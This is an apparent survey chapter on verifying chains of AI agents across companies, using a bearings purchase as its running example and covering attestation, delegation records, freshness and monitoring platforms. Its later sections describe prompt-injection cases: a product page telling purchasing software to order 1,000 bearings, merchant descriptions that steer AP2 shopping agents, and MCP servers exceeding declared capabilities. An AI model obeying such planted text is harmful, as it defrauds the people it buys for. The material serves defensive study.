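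The finance director can confirm the first premise for the orchestrator by reading its code. The premise would be false if an unmeasured configuration file could switch the check off, or if the language model decided whether to run it. The check must also cover the connection the orchestrator actually uses, which an attested channel can ensure. To confirm the premise for the supplier's agent, she would need the supplier's source code or the word of an auditor who has read it.

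The fourth premise is easy to overlook because a valid signature looks like proof of whatever the signer has signed. Cyberlogic, a logic for signed statements described in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023), makes the missing step explicit. It writes K ▷ φ for "K attests φ", and φ does not follow from that alone. It follows only if K has authority over φ, which means that

(K ▷ φ) ⇒ φ

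Let φ be the claim that the booking agent runs software that deletes the load's value after the booking. The finance director receives the statement A ▷ (B ▷ φ), in which the orchestrator, A, attests that the supplier's agent, B, attested φ. To conclude φ, she has to grant the orchestrator authority over what the supplier's agent attested, and grant the supplier's agent authority over φ. She can easily grant the first, since her own company wrote the orchestrator, but she may have no grounds for the second beyond a contract with the supplier.

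Authority to attest something also differs from authority to let others attest it. Early versions of Cyberlogic distinguished direct from indirect attestations so that a signer could limit further delegation. *A Logic of Sattestation* (2024) has a separate operator for an attester that may pass on its right to attest, either unchanged or in a narrower form. The IETF's *RFC 9334* is compatible with this distinction. A relying party can demand a verifier's own evidence before choosing whether to accept its statements about other machines. It can also restrict the kinds of information for which it accepts a given key. The finance director could therefore accept the supplier's agent as an authority only on hauliers' software.

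The fifth premise fails when two companies use the same word for different tests. The manufacturer might call a program "approved" only after somebody has read its source code and rebuilt it, while the supplier might approve any genuine TDX machine with current patches. The supplier's agent could then truthfully report that it had approved the booking agent, and the finance director would take the report to mean more than it does. Surapani and colleagues describe a related loss in delegation, where each hop compresses or drops some of the context. One remedy is to send the scope with the verdict. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes records that name the intended audience, the action and the purpose for which somebody may rely on them. Under that proposal, old or out-of-scope assurance leaves the relying party uncertain and does not count as a pass.

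### Two systems in which the inference holds

All five premises can be true at once, as two systems from 2018 illustrate. *S-FaaS* is a design for cloud services that run customers' small programs on demand in Intel SGX enclaves. Checking a new enclave for every request would be slow, so the customer checks one central enclave that distributes keys.

1. The central enclave generates a set of keys. Its evidence contains its own measurement, the hashes of the public keys, and the measurement that every worker enclave must have.
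2. The customer verifies this evidence.
3. When a worker starts, the central enclave checks the worker's evidence and gives it the private keys only if its measurement matches.
4. The worker uses those keys to communicate with the customer, who can conclude that it passed the check.

The customer knows that the central enclave's code performs the check because she has approved that code's measurement. The policy is a single hash in the evidence, so she can judge it, and there is little room to interpret it differently. Freshness is the weakest point, since a worker's keys show that it passed the check but not how long ago.

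Kosto, a marketplace for outsourced computation described in *Fair Marketplace for Secure Outsourced Computations* (2018), has a chain of three links. The customer verifies an enclave that a broker runs, and that enclave verifies a second one on the machine that will do the work. The second enclave verifies the program by a local check, which works because both are on the same machine.

In both systems the same people designed every link, so a customer who understands the design understands the whole chain. The manufacturer could copy the method by having the orchestrator accept only one measurement for the supplier's agent, whose code would accept only one measurement for the booking agent. But the supplier and the haulier write their own software, and every update to either program would break the chain until the company upstream approved it.

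### Three ways to organise the checks

Checking takes the least work when each party checks only the next one. The bearings order then needs three checks of hardware evidence, and nobody has to keep reference values for more than one other party's software. The supplier can also keep its choice of haulier private. But the finance director sees only the orchestrator's measurement. Her beliefs about the booking agent depend on all ten premises, half of which concern code that the supplier wrote.

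She could instead have all the evidence sent to her and apply her own policy to each agent. The agents would still have to check one another before sending data, because her verdict might come too late, so the number of checks would rise to five. She would need reference values from three companies, and she would learn which haulier the supplier uses and which firmware each company runs. The IETF warns that this kind of information helps an attacker choose a target, and advises that a party that only relays evidence should not expect to read it. The orchestrator could therefore relay the supplier's and haulier's evidence in encrypted form.

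Even with all the evidence, she has to rely on the supplier's code, because only that code can guarantee that the booking agent it checked is the one it used.

The remaining possibility is a common verifier that checks all three agents and gives each a signed result to show the others. A credential broker works in much the same way. Several verifiers could share the checking, as they can for a single machine. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes such a service for agents on different hosts. The service relays challenges between two agents, stores the results of earlier checks, and issues session tokens tied to particular running agents. Each agent's private keys stay inside its protected environment.

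| | Each party checks the next | All evidence goes to the finance director | A common verifier checks everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence checks for one purchase | 3 | 5 | 3, or 4 if she also checks the verifier |
| The same, if an auditor and an insurer also want to rely on the chain | 5 | 11 | 3, if all of them trust the verifier's key |
| What she learns | The orchestrator's measurement | The measurements and firmware versions of all three agents | A verdict on each agent |
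| What others learn | Each agent sees the next one's evidence | Each agent sees the next one's evidence | The verifier sees all the evidence and may learn who deals with whom |
| What remains unproved | That the supplier's policy and timing would satisfy her | That the supplier's agent used the booking agent whose evidence she has | That the verifier is honest, and its rules and stored verdicts are good enough |

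The common verifier scales best because its work grows with the number of agents, not the number of pairs. If 20 companies' agents all dealt with one another, pairwise checking would take 380 checks, one in each direction for every pair, whereas a common verifier would make 20. Agreeing on the verifier is difficult, however. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) observes that in existing proposals each relying party configures its trust in a verifier beforehand, one relationship at a time. The manufacturer and the haulier have no contract and may never have heard of each other, so neither is likely to hold the key of the other's verifier. The paper proposes a shared ledger to fill this gap.

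None of these ways of organising the checks limits where the booking agent sends the value next. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with MICA, a firmware extension for confidential-computing hardware. A customer specifies which enclaves may communicate with each other and with the host, including limits that apply across a whole pipeline. The hardware's evidence then describes the group and its permitted channels, so an outsider can verify that data cannot leave even if one program misuses a channel. Group attestation took 246 to 598 milliseconds, and loading the policy took about 1.5 seconds. MICA suits a customer who sets up the whole pipeline, but for the bearings order, three companies would have to install the firmware and agree on one policy.

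It may be easier not to send the value. If the haulier's insurance covers any load worth up to €20,000, the booking agent only needs to know that this load is within the limit. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system for such cases using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Its main example is a proof that a client's order is within a cap. A proof about a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check, and was 608 bytes long.

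Such a proof covers only the number the agent put into it, which may not be the number in the order. Gopalakrishna therefore ties the proof to evidence from the enclave that read the number, but has tested this only with a mock attestation authority. The system can either check proofs at every hop or combine them. One combined proof of 16 statements took 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 for separate proofs, and roughly halved the checking time. But making it took about 173 milliseconds, and the audit log contained less detail about each hop.

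### How old the deepest check can be

Each party in the chain sets its own limit on how old a result may be, and the limits add up. If three parties each accept results up to ten minutes old, the last may be relying indirectly on a result that is up to thirty minutes old.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The supplier's agent checks the booking agent |
| 12:10 | The supplier's agent, still relying on that check, gives evidence to the orchestrator |
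| 12:20 | The orchestrator, still relying on that evidence, gives its own evidence to the finance director |
| 12:30 | She relies on the orchestrator's evidence and approves the order |

Nobody has broken the ten-minute rule, but the check of the booking agent is half an hour old. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the three limits, the deepest check can be as old as

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ = 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 minutes

If the haulier had discovered a back door at 12:01 and withdrawn that build, the finance director could still have approved the order 29 minutes later. RFC 9334 describes adding up delays in the same way for a single attester. In one of its examples, the relying party adds the time since it sent its own nonce to the delay between the original evidence and the presentation of the result, and compares the sum with its limit.

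At 12:30, the check of the booking agent is at worst 30 minutes old. It is at most ten minutes old if the measured code of the orchestrator and the supplier's agent enforces the ten-minute rule at every use, and neither program has changed since its last check. But the finance director's information about the supplier's agent is 20 minutes old, so she cannot be sure that the agent still runs that code.

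She can shorten the delay by giving each hop a third of her own limit, so a ten-minute total allows each three minutes and 20 seconds. Alternatively, each result could include the time of the oldest check beneath it, provided someone in the chain has a trustworthy clock. The strictest method is to send one nonce down the whole chain and require it in every agent's evidence. If all three agents ran on TDX and responded one after another, Rudy's measurements suggest a wait of about four seconds. With this method, the supplier's agent could no longer reuse one check of the booking agent for all its customers.

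### Who delegated to whom

Enclave checks establish what software each agent runs, but not who asked it to act. Suppose 4,000 bearings arrive instead of 400. The supplier says its agent received the larger order from the orchestrator, and the manufacturer denies it. To settle such disputes, Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, design records that show which company released a given output and whether one company authorised the delegation to the next.

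The service that hosts an agent hashes the output the agent releases and signs a record containing the hash, the time, an expiry date, a nonce and the agent's position in the chain. The language model cannot access the signing key and does not fill in the record. For delegation, Liu and Yu compare three ways of linking an agent's record to that of its parent, the agent that called it.

- In a signed linked list, each record contains a hash of its parent's record. Removing a record from the middle, or altering an earlier one, breaks the next hash.
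- In a Merkle chain, each record contains the root of a Merkle tree over all the records before it. Someone who needs to check only one ancestor can then do so with a short proof.
- In a co-signed graph, both companies sign each link that crosses from one to the other. The signed text contains a hash of the parent's record and nearly the whole of the child's.

They differ in what someone who steals the child's signing key can forge. In the linked list and the Merkle chain, only the child signs the link, so a thief with the supplier's key could hash any of the orchestrator's records he had seen and sign a new record claiming that the orchestrator had delegated an order for 4,000 bearings. Every hash and signature would be valid. In the co-signed graph, the thief would also need the manufacturer's signature on that link. Liu and Yu prove that he could produce one only with negligible probability,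 assuming that the signature scheme and the hash function are secure.

| | Linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the child's key claims a false parent | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Thief with both companies' keys invents a link | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Time to check the links at depth five | 24.3 µs | 72.7 µs | 499.2 µs |
| Mean time for a live task (770.8 ms without records) | 826.2 ms | Not measured | 813.1 ms |

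Liu and Yu's abstract gives the microsecond figures as the time per hop, but their evaluation section reports the same figures for a chain of depth five. One hop may therefore take about a fifth of that time, though under either reading it is trivial compared with a call to a language model. The figures also exclude the time to check the records' own signatures and output hashes.

The live test ran a parent agent, a child agent and a tool server as separate processes on one computer, which stood in for three companies. The child called the tool and wrote its answer with a local Llama 3.1 model. The test ran 30 tasks in each setting. Generating the answer took 681.3 of the 813.1 milliseconds. The co-signed graph was 5.5% slower than keeping no records, but faster than the linked list, which does less work, so part of the differences is probably noise. In a separate test on three Amazon servers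 in different data-centre zones, issuing the records took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking them took 5.0, not counting connection encryption or model calls.

The co-signed graph needs the parent's service to be online during delegation. If the service refuses or doesn't answer, the delegation fails. This requirement is acceptable for an order between companies, but it is a nuisance for an agent that delegates hundreds of small tasks within one company, where Liu and Yu recommend the linked list.

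A bigger limitation is that Liu and Yu trust the hosting service that signs the outputs without attesting it. A supplier could alter that service to sign an output its agent never produced. If the signing service ran in an enclave and its public key were included in the evidence, each record would be tied to measured code, much as Sokolov proposes for records of an agent's actions. Liu and Yu's tests included no hardware evidence.

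A valid chain of signatures also does not show that each agent passed the order on faithfully. The supplier's agent legitimately rewrites the order when it asks for a booking, so its output always differs from its input. *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out that signing again at every hop does not help, because a faulty component can sign anything. It proposes that each message list its security-relevant fields, such as the amount to pay, and that a checker compare these fields before and after the hop to verify that the agent was allowed to make each change. The checker might accept a change from "400 bearings" to "eight pallets" but would reject an increase in the amount to pay.

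### The missing calculus

Forough and colleagues at Imperial College London concluded in their May 2026 survey that nobody had proposed a complete calculus for chains of agents, meaning a set of rules for combining the claims made at each hop into a conclusion about the whole chain. The calculus would have to cover execution integrity, provenance, freshness, revocation and the scope of each delegation, and let a verifier check a long chain efficiently. They say that whether a user can trust an agent further down the chain depends on what the claims mean, how delegation works, and whether any intermediary has the authority to attest others.

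By early October 2026 several papers had covered parts of this list, but none appears to have covered all of it. Liu and Yu's records cover provenance, and *CONTINUITY* covers the scope of delegated actions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) offers a formal model for withdrawing an agent's authority after it has delegated work to others. Its software gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, but its conclusions about several providers come from the model, not from tests on real services. An individual IETF draft (2026) describes a "transitive chain of trust" from a host to a program on that host, not from one agent to another. VET's composition theorem combines proofs of one agent's calls and does not guarantee that they are fresh.

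Copland, a formal language for attestation requests, can express part of the problem. It lets one machine ask a second to obtain evidence from a third, and these requests can be nested to any depth. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) describes the operator for remote requests. The finance director could use Copland to write down who must measure whom, in what order, and where the evidence goes. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) turns such a request into a graph of events and data flows to study where an adversary could tamper with the evidence on its way. This work helps in analyzing how evidence moves, but a relying party must still decide whether to accept the supplier's policy.

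Even a complete set of rules for enclaves could not fix a chain with an unverifiable step near its start. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) defines "chain verifiability depth" as how far along a chain verification holds. Its method is replay, which means running an agent's declared model again on the same input and comparing the results. If one agent's work cannot be checked by replay, replaying the next agent proves only that it faithfully processed an unverified input. In the bearings purchase, the closed model compares the offers before the orchestrator chooses a supplier. Even with perfect evidence from the supplier's agent and the booking agent, the choice of supplier would still depend on an answer that nobody can verify.

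Another approach replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score that falls with distance. In *NostrAgent* (2026), agents sign statements of confidence in one another, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for each. If p stands for a path of such statements from A to B, and |p| for the number of steps in it, the score is

trust(A, B) = 1 − ∏ₚ (1 − d^|p| · w₁ ⋯ w_|p|)

where d is 0.5 by default. With full confidence at every step, one step gives 0.5 and a path of three gives 0.125. Two separate paths of three steps give about 0.23, because the formula treats each path as independent evidence. It would do so even if both paths passed through companies that relied on the same careless verifier. The weights are also the agents' opinions and not hardware evidence, so a score of 0.125 does not tell the finance director which of the ten premises is in doubt.

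*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) describes a method from the study of security protocols that could identify the doubtful premises. The method looks for the smallest sets of assumptions under which a protocol meets its goal, by listing the attacks on the protocol and the assumptions that would rule out each one. A set is sufficient if, for every attack, it contains at least one assumption that rules that attack out. In one example, an attacker needs two secret keys to forge a message, so it is enough that either key stays secret. A co-signed link has the same structure, because forging one requires both companies' keys. With a linked list, the child's key has to stay secret.

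Mittal and Thakkar computed the smallest sets of assumptions for 18 goals across ten protocols, and ran their search on artificial problems with up to 80 candidate assumptions. The booking agent's ten premises would be a smaller problem. But their method handles assumptions about keys, fresh values and channels. A protocol checker can test whether a key stays secret, but someone would first have to express premises like "the supplier's policy is one the manufacturer accepts" or "the claims mean the same at each hop" in a form it could test.

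## Agents that choose their tools and sub-agents while running

When the manufacturer builds the orchestrator's image, nobody can yet name the agents that will take part in the bearings order, though the finance director can name them once the order has gone out. The orchestrator picks a supplier only after it has read the agreements, searched for prices and received the closed model's comparison, and none of those results exists at launch. The launch measurement depends only on the image, so the orchestrator's evidence contains the same hash even if Monday's order goes to one supplier and Thursday's to another.

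Tools cause the same difficulty, because a tool server can add a function written after the image was built. But the manufacturer can govern later choices by building into the image a closed list of permitted parts, a rule that every new part must satisfy before it is admitted, or code that keeps a signed record of each choice.

### A closed list

The orchestrator's code could refuse to contact any supplier not on a list in the measured image. Before the order, anyone with the list knows every company that could receive the manufacturer's data, and the contract store needs to know this before it releases an agreement. After the order, the evidence shows that the agent contacted only listed suppliers, but not which one it used.

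How quickly the list goes out of date depends on what its entries contain. Suppose the manufacturer has 30 suppliers and each updates its agent once a month. If the entries are measurements, the list changes 360 times a year, and each change gives the orchestrator a new hash that the store and the finance director's verifier have to approve. If the entries are the suppliers' public keys, the list changes only when a supplier joins, leaves or replaces a key, but each supplier can run any software it likes. Either way, the agent cannot buy from a cheaper supplier that is not on the list. A closed list suits parts that seldom change, such as a payment service.

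### An admission rule

Instead of naming suppliers, the image could contain a test. For example, the orchestrator might accept any sub-agent that runs on a patched Intel or AMD processor and whose build has both a transparency log receipt and an approved auditor's signature. If R is the rule, p a part, e its evidence and t the time, the code calls p only when

R(p, e, t) = accept

The measurement covers the rule R and the code that applies it. A verifier can therefore conclude that every part the orchestrator called had passed R, including parts written after the image was built. New suppliers can join without changing the hash. The conclusion fails if R reads an unmeasured file, such as a list of auditors that the cloud provider can edit, or if the language model decides whether to apply the rule.

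Before the order, the contract store can identify the test but not the program that will take it. It should therefore be designed on the assumption that its document will reach the worst program that could pass. After the order, the store can establish only that some program passed.

### A running record

The orchestrator could also add an entry to a register each time it chooses a part:

rᵢ = Hash(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hash(dᵢ))

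Here dᵢ describes the i-th part and includes its address, its key and any evidence it supplied. TDX's RTMRs work this way, since software can append to them but cannot set them to a chosen value. The manufacturer's orchestrator runs on SEV-SNP, where it could use a virtual TPM, which is a software version of the chip that is protected from the rest of the machine. The code has to add the entry before it calls the part, because otherwise a crash between the two steps could leave a call with no entry.

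The finance director checks the record by obtaining the descriptions and a fresh report that covers the final register value, then recomputing the chain. A missing or altered entry in the middle changes the result. Missing entries at the end are harder to detect, because a shortened list still matches an old report. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure* has this weakness because it doesn't record how long the chain should be. A closing entry, together with a nonce that the director sends after the agent has finished, would prevent this.

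| | What a verifier learns before the action | What a verifier learns after the action | What happens when a supplier joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Every part the agent could call | The agent called nothing else | The orchestrator's hash changes |
| Admission rule | The test that every part must pass | Every part it called had passed | Nothing |
| Running record | The choices made so far | Each choice, in order, with its evidence | The next order that uses the supplier adds an entry |

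The contract store has to decide before the agent picks a supplier, so a record cannot help it. The record is most useful to the finance director, who reviews the purchase afterwards and wants to know which supplier learned what. The manufacturer can combine the methods, as two research systems do.

### Omega: many agents on one attested platform

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs many agents in one SEV-SNP virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Starting a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent would be slow, at about 18 seconds each, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 per server.

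The design uses privilege levels that the processor enforces inside the virtual machine. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The platform's operating software and a control layer that starts agents and checks what they do run below it. Agents and the model server run at the lowest level. Each agent runs in a *trustlet*, a sandbox with its own memory and no direct access to the network or disk. An agent has to go through the control layer to call a model, a tool or another agent.

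Each application has a supervisor program that selects the model and starts the agents it needs. It can also select adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. The models, adapters and agents all come from a registry where developers deposit them, so new agents can appear long after launch. Omega covers them with what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation.

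1. At start-up the processor measures the monitor. The software that loads next is measured into a virtual TPM, and start-up continues only if the values match references stored in the monitor.
2. A user sends a nonce and receives a hardware report, as in the database example, with a hash of the GPU's evidence added. The user and the platform then agree on an encryption key.
3. When a request first needs an application, the platform fetches its code, model, adapters and policy from the registry, hashes each one and keeps the hashes.
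4. When the agent finishes, the platform hashes the user's request, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and a new nonce in one report.

The report identifies an agent by everything that went into it, so the same code with a different adapter has a different identity. The user can see which adapter was used. Most of the saving comes from hashing only new components.

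| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 s |
| Attesting the model | 15.6 s |
| Attesting an agent | 1.6 s |
| Attesting a request and its result | About 0.2 s |
| Checking one tool call against the policy | 39.8 ms, under 2.5% of the time for a model call |

The first request on a new machine therefore needs about 26 seconds of attestation. Another agent that uses a model already in memory should need less than two seconds. Omega starts an agent about 181 times faster than a separate confidential virtual machine and uses about a tenth of the memory. In tests on simulated websites, each turn of an agent's loop took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines. It took 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, neither of which had GPU protection. These comparisons exclude measurement time.

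The control layer enforces policies outside the agent's memory, so an agent that has followed a malicious instruction cannot edit them. A policy can name the permitted servers and functions, restrict the arguments, cap the number of calls, or require the user's approval. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack that plant instructions in the agent's context. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without policies and never with them, although for one kind this depends on the user refusing a suspicious request. They wrote each policy with its attack in mind, so the test shows that enforcement works, but not that a company would think of the right policy in advance.

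The task sometimes failed even when the attack was blocked. The largest model made the correct tool call in 99% of cases normally, 71.2% with planted instructions, and 81% with both planted instructions and an active policy.

Omega's guarantees are weaker for components outside its platform. Its threat model requires that external tools be measured and included in the agent's identity, and its security analysis credits tool attestation with stopping poisoned tools. But the attestation protocol lists the platform, GPU, agent code, models, adapters, policies and inputs, but not external tools. Omega therefore doesn't cover the price-search tool, which has no measurement, or the closed model, whose weights it would have to load. If the manufacturer moved its orchestrator and open-weight model onto Omega, the supplier's agent would still be identified only by an address that the policy permits.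 Omega also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured after it passes attestation, and it does not defend against physical attacks or against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing.

The prototype lacks the privilege levels and measured start-up that the design depends on. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a small benchmark that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time. They also used the Tamarin prover to show that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega platform computed the reported result for that user's request. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that the channel to the registry is secure. It covers the protocol but not the isolation missing from the prototype.

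### KNOX: a new list for every request

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) makes a closed list for each request, so the list need not be fixed when the manufacturer builds the image. It is meant for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled settings in which the EU's AI Act and similar laws let authorities observe an AI system before it goes on the market. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the regulators want evidence of the system's behaviour that they can check for themselves.

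KNOX uses separate models for planning and execution. The planner reads only the user's prompt and writes the plan before any tool returns output. The executor carries out the plan and reads the tools' output, which may contain malicious instructions. Both models run in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, together with a program called the reference monitor.

The plan becomes an *attested policy manifest*. It contains the expected tool calls e₁, …, eₙ in order with their parameters, the applicable regulations, and the stopping conditions. It also lists the system calls (requests to the operating system's kernel) that the planned tools need. A signed statement ties the manifest to the prompt, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive manifest.

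Before the executor's next action α takes effect, the monitor compares it with the call expected at that position, j:

Hash(α) = Hash(eⱼ)

A call fails the monitor's check if it uses a different tool, has a changed parameter or comes out of order. The monitor also checks the system calls and stopping conditions, and uses another language model to judge whether a disclosure complies with GDPR or HIPAA.

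The monitor records every action, check, output and refusal as a node in an *attested execution graph*. If mᵢ is the hash of the i-th node's contents and seqᵢ its sequence number, the nodes form a chain:

cᵢ = Hash(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

A second hash, the structure root, covers the shape of the graph. When the run ends, one piece of hardware evidence covers the structure root, the key that signed each entry, and the last link of the chain. A verifier recomputes both hashes, checks which models ran, and compares each permitted call with the manifest. It treats a consistent graph without hardware evidence as an unfinished run, so nobody can cut off the end of a record and pass off the rest as complete.

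With one executor, the graph is a single line of actions, even if the executor switches between tasks. With several sub-agents, the planner divides the work and records the division, and each sub-agent gets its own branch and list of expected calls. Because the structure root covers all the branches, a verifier can detect whether anyone added or removed a sub-agent in the record. Duddu and colleagues tested up to six tasks and six sub-agents.

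| Check | Result with three executor models |
|---|---|
| Tool calls match the plan | Blocked every deviation and allowed every planned call |
| System calls stay within the permitted set | The monitor alone stopped 74% of violations in 100 cases; with filters in the kernel, all of them |
| Disclosures comply with regulations | Blocked 81.8% to 100% of non-compliant disclosures and allowed 90% to 96% of compliant ones |
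| Execution stops when it should | Correct every time |

The perfect scores come from exact comparisons, which leave little room for error. A language model makes the judgement about regulations, and with one of the three executors it let through almost a fifth of the forbidden disclosures.

Running all four checks together increased running time by 0.023% to 0.083% for a single agent and by at most 0.419% for several agents. No check added more than 0.7% on its own. These figures exclude the judging model's running time and the slowdown from running inside enclaves, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at below 7% from earlier benchmarks. The tools in the experiments were functions that returned placeholder text, so the percentages are relative to the models' own running time.

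KNOX assumes one server with both kinds of enclave, standard open-weight models from trusted public sources, and an attacker who has no physical access to the machine. Side channels remain a risk. The hardware evidence also doesn't directly prove that the kernel installed the filters for a particular prompt. Duddu and colleagues suggest recording the filters in one of TDX's run-time registers, but have not yet done so.

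The purchasing agent fits this design badly. The plan has to state each call's parameters before any tool has returned a result, so the planner would need the supplier's name before the price search. KNOX's planner also starts its own sub-agents, whereas the supplier's agent belongs to another company. The manufacturer could split the purchase into two requests. The first would end with a comparison of offers, and an employee would then name the supplier in the second. The supplier would appear in an attested manifest before the agent contacted it, but the agent would no longer choose the supplier itself.

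### Later agents and observed actions

In Omega and KNOX, one platform starts every agent that it attests. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* covers requests that pass between organisations. In its simulation, when a request enters the federation, a monitor verifies the caller's identity and certificate and attests the first agent. When that agent passes the request to an agent in another organisation, the only entry check is whether the organisation's membership has been revoked. If the second organisation had swapped its agent's model, the monitor would not detect it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure* describes this as a simplification, since a real deployment would send the signature and certificate with every hop and attest the receiving agent there.

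The rules for individual tool calls do apply at later agents. In one attack, an organisation told another to change its own records, and the rules raised the share of failed attempts from 16% to 71%. Some attempts still succeeded because the relevant rule takes effect only when the agent calls the database's write function. If the manufacturer's purchase worked like the simulation, the orchestrator would be checked thoroughly, but the supplier's agent and the booking agent would not.

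A monitor can also attest what a new component does instead of what it is. *Attestation is All You Need* does this for agents on shared scientific computers, using a system called AEGIS. Each agent receives a signed profile that limits its files, network connections, tools, running time and data sharing. A program in the operating system's kernel watches the agent's system calls, and every second a collector on the machine signs a summary of them. A central verifier compares the summary with the profile and also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its file access, suspend it or end it.

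AEGIS detected all four test attacks in each of three trials, typically half a second after they began, and raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows. But it detects a violation only after it has happened. By then, the attacks had sent out a median of between 50 and 519 bytes, and even 50 bytes could be enough to reveal a discount.

AEGIS works only if the kernel and the collector can be trusted, and the manufacturer could support that assumption by including both in the orchestrator's measured image. The method would then cover any tool the agent started inside that machine, even one not on any list. It would show much less about the supplier's agent, because that agent's system calls happen on the supplier's computer and the manufacturer would see only the connection to it.

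### Whether the rule is good enough

Someone could object that a measured rule only moves the problem. The finance director wanted to know whether the supplier's agent was trustworthy. She now knows that it passed a test, but she still has to find out whether the test is any good, and she can't learn that from a hash.

The experiments give this objection some support. In a controlled test, AEGIS's full profile detected all four attacks. Removing any one of its four specialised checks let one attack through, and a profile that checked only file paths detected none. The collector would have signed the evidence the same way each time. If a function name were misspelled in an Omega policy that caps purchases, the count would stay at zero and the cap would have no effect. If a KNOX planner read 400 bearings as 4,000, the manifest would contain the wrong quantity and the monitor would enforce it.

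Some bad behaviour also looks the same as legitimate work. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure*, one attack combined private records from two offices, which an ordinary task may also need to do. The system flags such requests for review, because blocking them all would also stop legitimate work.

Judging the rule is still easier than judging every build, because the finance director has to assess one short text that rarely changes instead of 360 builds a year. The contract store and an outside auditor can also read the rule and test it against programs that should fail. *Attestation is All You Need* recommends that people review profiles when the stakes are high, even though its system can generate profiles with a language model.

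How much a review can establish depends on what the rule has to decide. A reviewer can easily see that a limit of 20,000 euros will stop a larger order. A rule that forbids the agent to reveal one supplier's discount to another is much harder to judge, because the model can express a discount in many ways. The manufacturer can avoid that judgement by restricting what the supplier's agent receives. If the orchestrator's code sends only a part number, a quantity and a delivery date, in fixed fields that it fills from the employee's request, the message has no place for a discount. Even a weak admission rule would then put the manufacturer's secrets at little risk, although the supplier's agent could still promise a false delivery date.

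## Unmeasured inputs from tools, retrieval and other agents

If the supplier's agent promises a false delivery date, the promise reaches the orchestrator as text. Price pages, supply agreements and the closed model's comparison arrive the same way. The manufacturer can ask three questions about such text:

- Source: did it come from the party it appears to come from?
- Integrity: did anyone alter it on the way?
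- Content: is it true, and is it safe to act on?

Attestation and signatures help show where an input came from and whether it was altered, but not whether its content is true or safe. If the supplier signs the delivery date, the signature shows only that someone with the supplier's key signed it. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the answers of model APIs, excludes factual correctness from its goals and notes that a malicious issuer's signature proves only that the issuer signed. Similarly, Forough and colleagues point out that an attested tool in an enclave can return harmful instructions while running exactly the software that its measurement identifies.

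### A changed order that passes every check

Suppose the closed model's developer attests its servers, the price-comparison company moves its search tool into an enclave, and the supplier's agent runs an audited build, which resolves the manufacturer's remaining problems with evidence. An employee asks for 400 bearings, which should cost €7,200 at €18 each. The search tool fetches a supplier's product page that contains an instruction for purchasing software to order 1,000. The closed model recommends that quantity, and the orchestrator places an order for €18,000.

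This is prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. An attacker only has to write something the agent will read, and needs no access to any of the six parts. The attacker could be the supplier, or a stranger who posts a review on the supplier's site.

| Check | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator's measurement | The manufacturer's approved code launched |
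| Search tool's evidence and attested channel | The approved tool sent the page, and nobody altered it on the way to the orchestrator |
| Supplier's web certificate | The page came from the supplier's own site |
| Closed model's evidence | The declared model produced the recommendation from the prompt it received |
| Log receipts and credentials | Every build is public and every caller has the right name |
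| Admission rule | The supplier's agent runs a build that an auditor approved |
| Spending limit | €18,000 is below the €20,000 limit |
| Running record | It lists every part that the agent chose, in order |

Each of these checks compares something with a value or rule fixed in advance. The supplier's page is in the influence set but not in the measured set, so none of the checks covers its content. The conditional claim about the orchestrator also remains true, because the orchestrator's code did produce this output from these replies.

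Agents that shop for consumers can fail in a similar way. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a purchase in signed statements called mandates, which cover the user's intent, the cart and the payment. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested what a merchant could do by changing only its product descriptions. In 90% of trials the agent fetched another user's payment details, and in 56% it assembled a cart that did not match what the user had seen but still passed the protocol's checks.

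The remaining attack contained no instruction, only a single factual claim about stock or about how one product related to another. It moved the agent to a more expensive item in 73.3% of trials, and training a model to ignore commands in web pages does not address it. These rates come from the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, but the factual claim worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested. On one of the two models from other companies, it succeeded only 1.2% of the time, so the choice of model matters. AP2's second version addressed some earlier attacks, but *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) finds that AP2's signatures still protect a transaction only after signing, not the inputs that shape it.

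### The Model Context Protocol and AttestMCP

Knowing where a message came from has some value, and *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) helps show how much. It analyzes the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification and finds three weaknesses.

- A tool server declares its own capabilities, and the client cannot check them. A server that claimed only to supply documents can later ask the agent's model to generate text.
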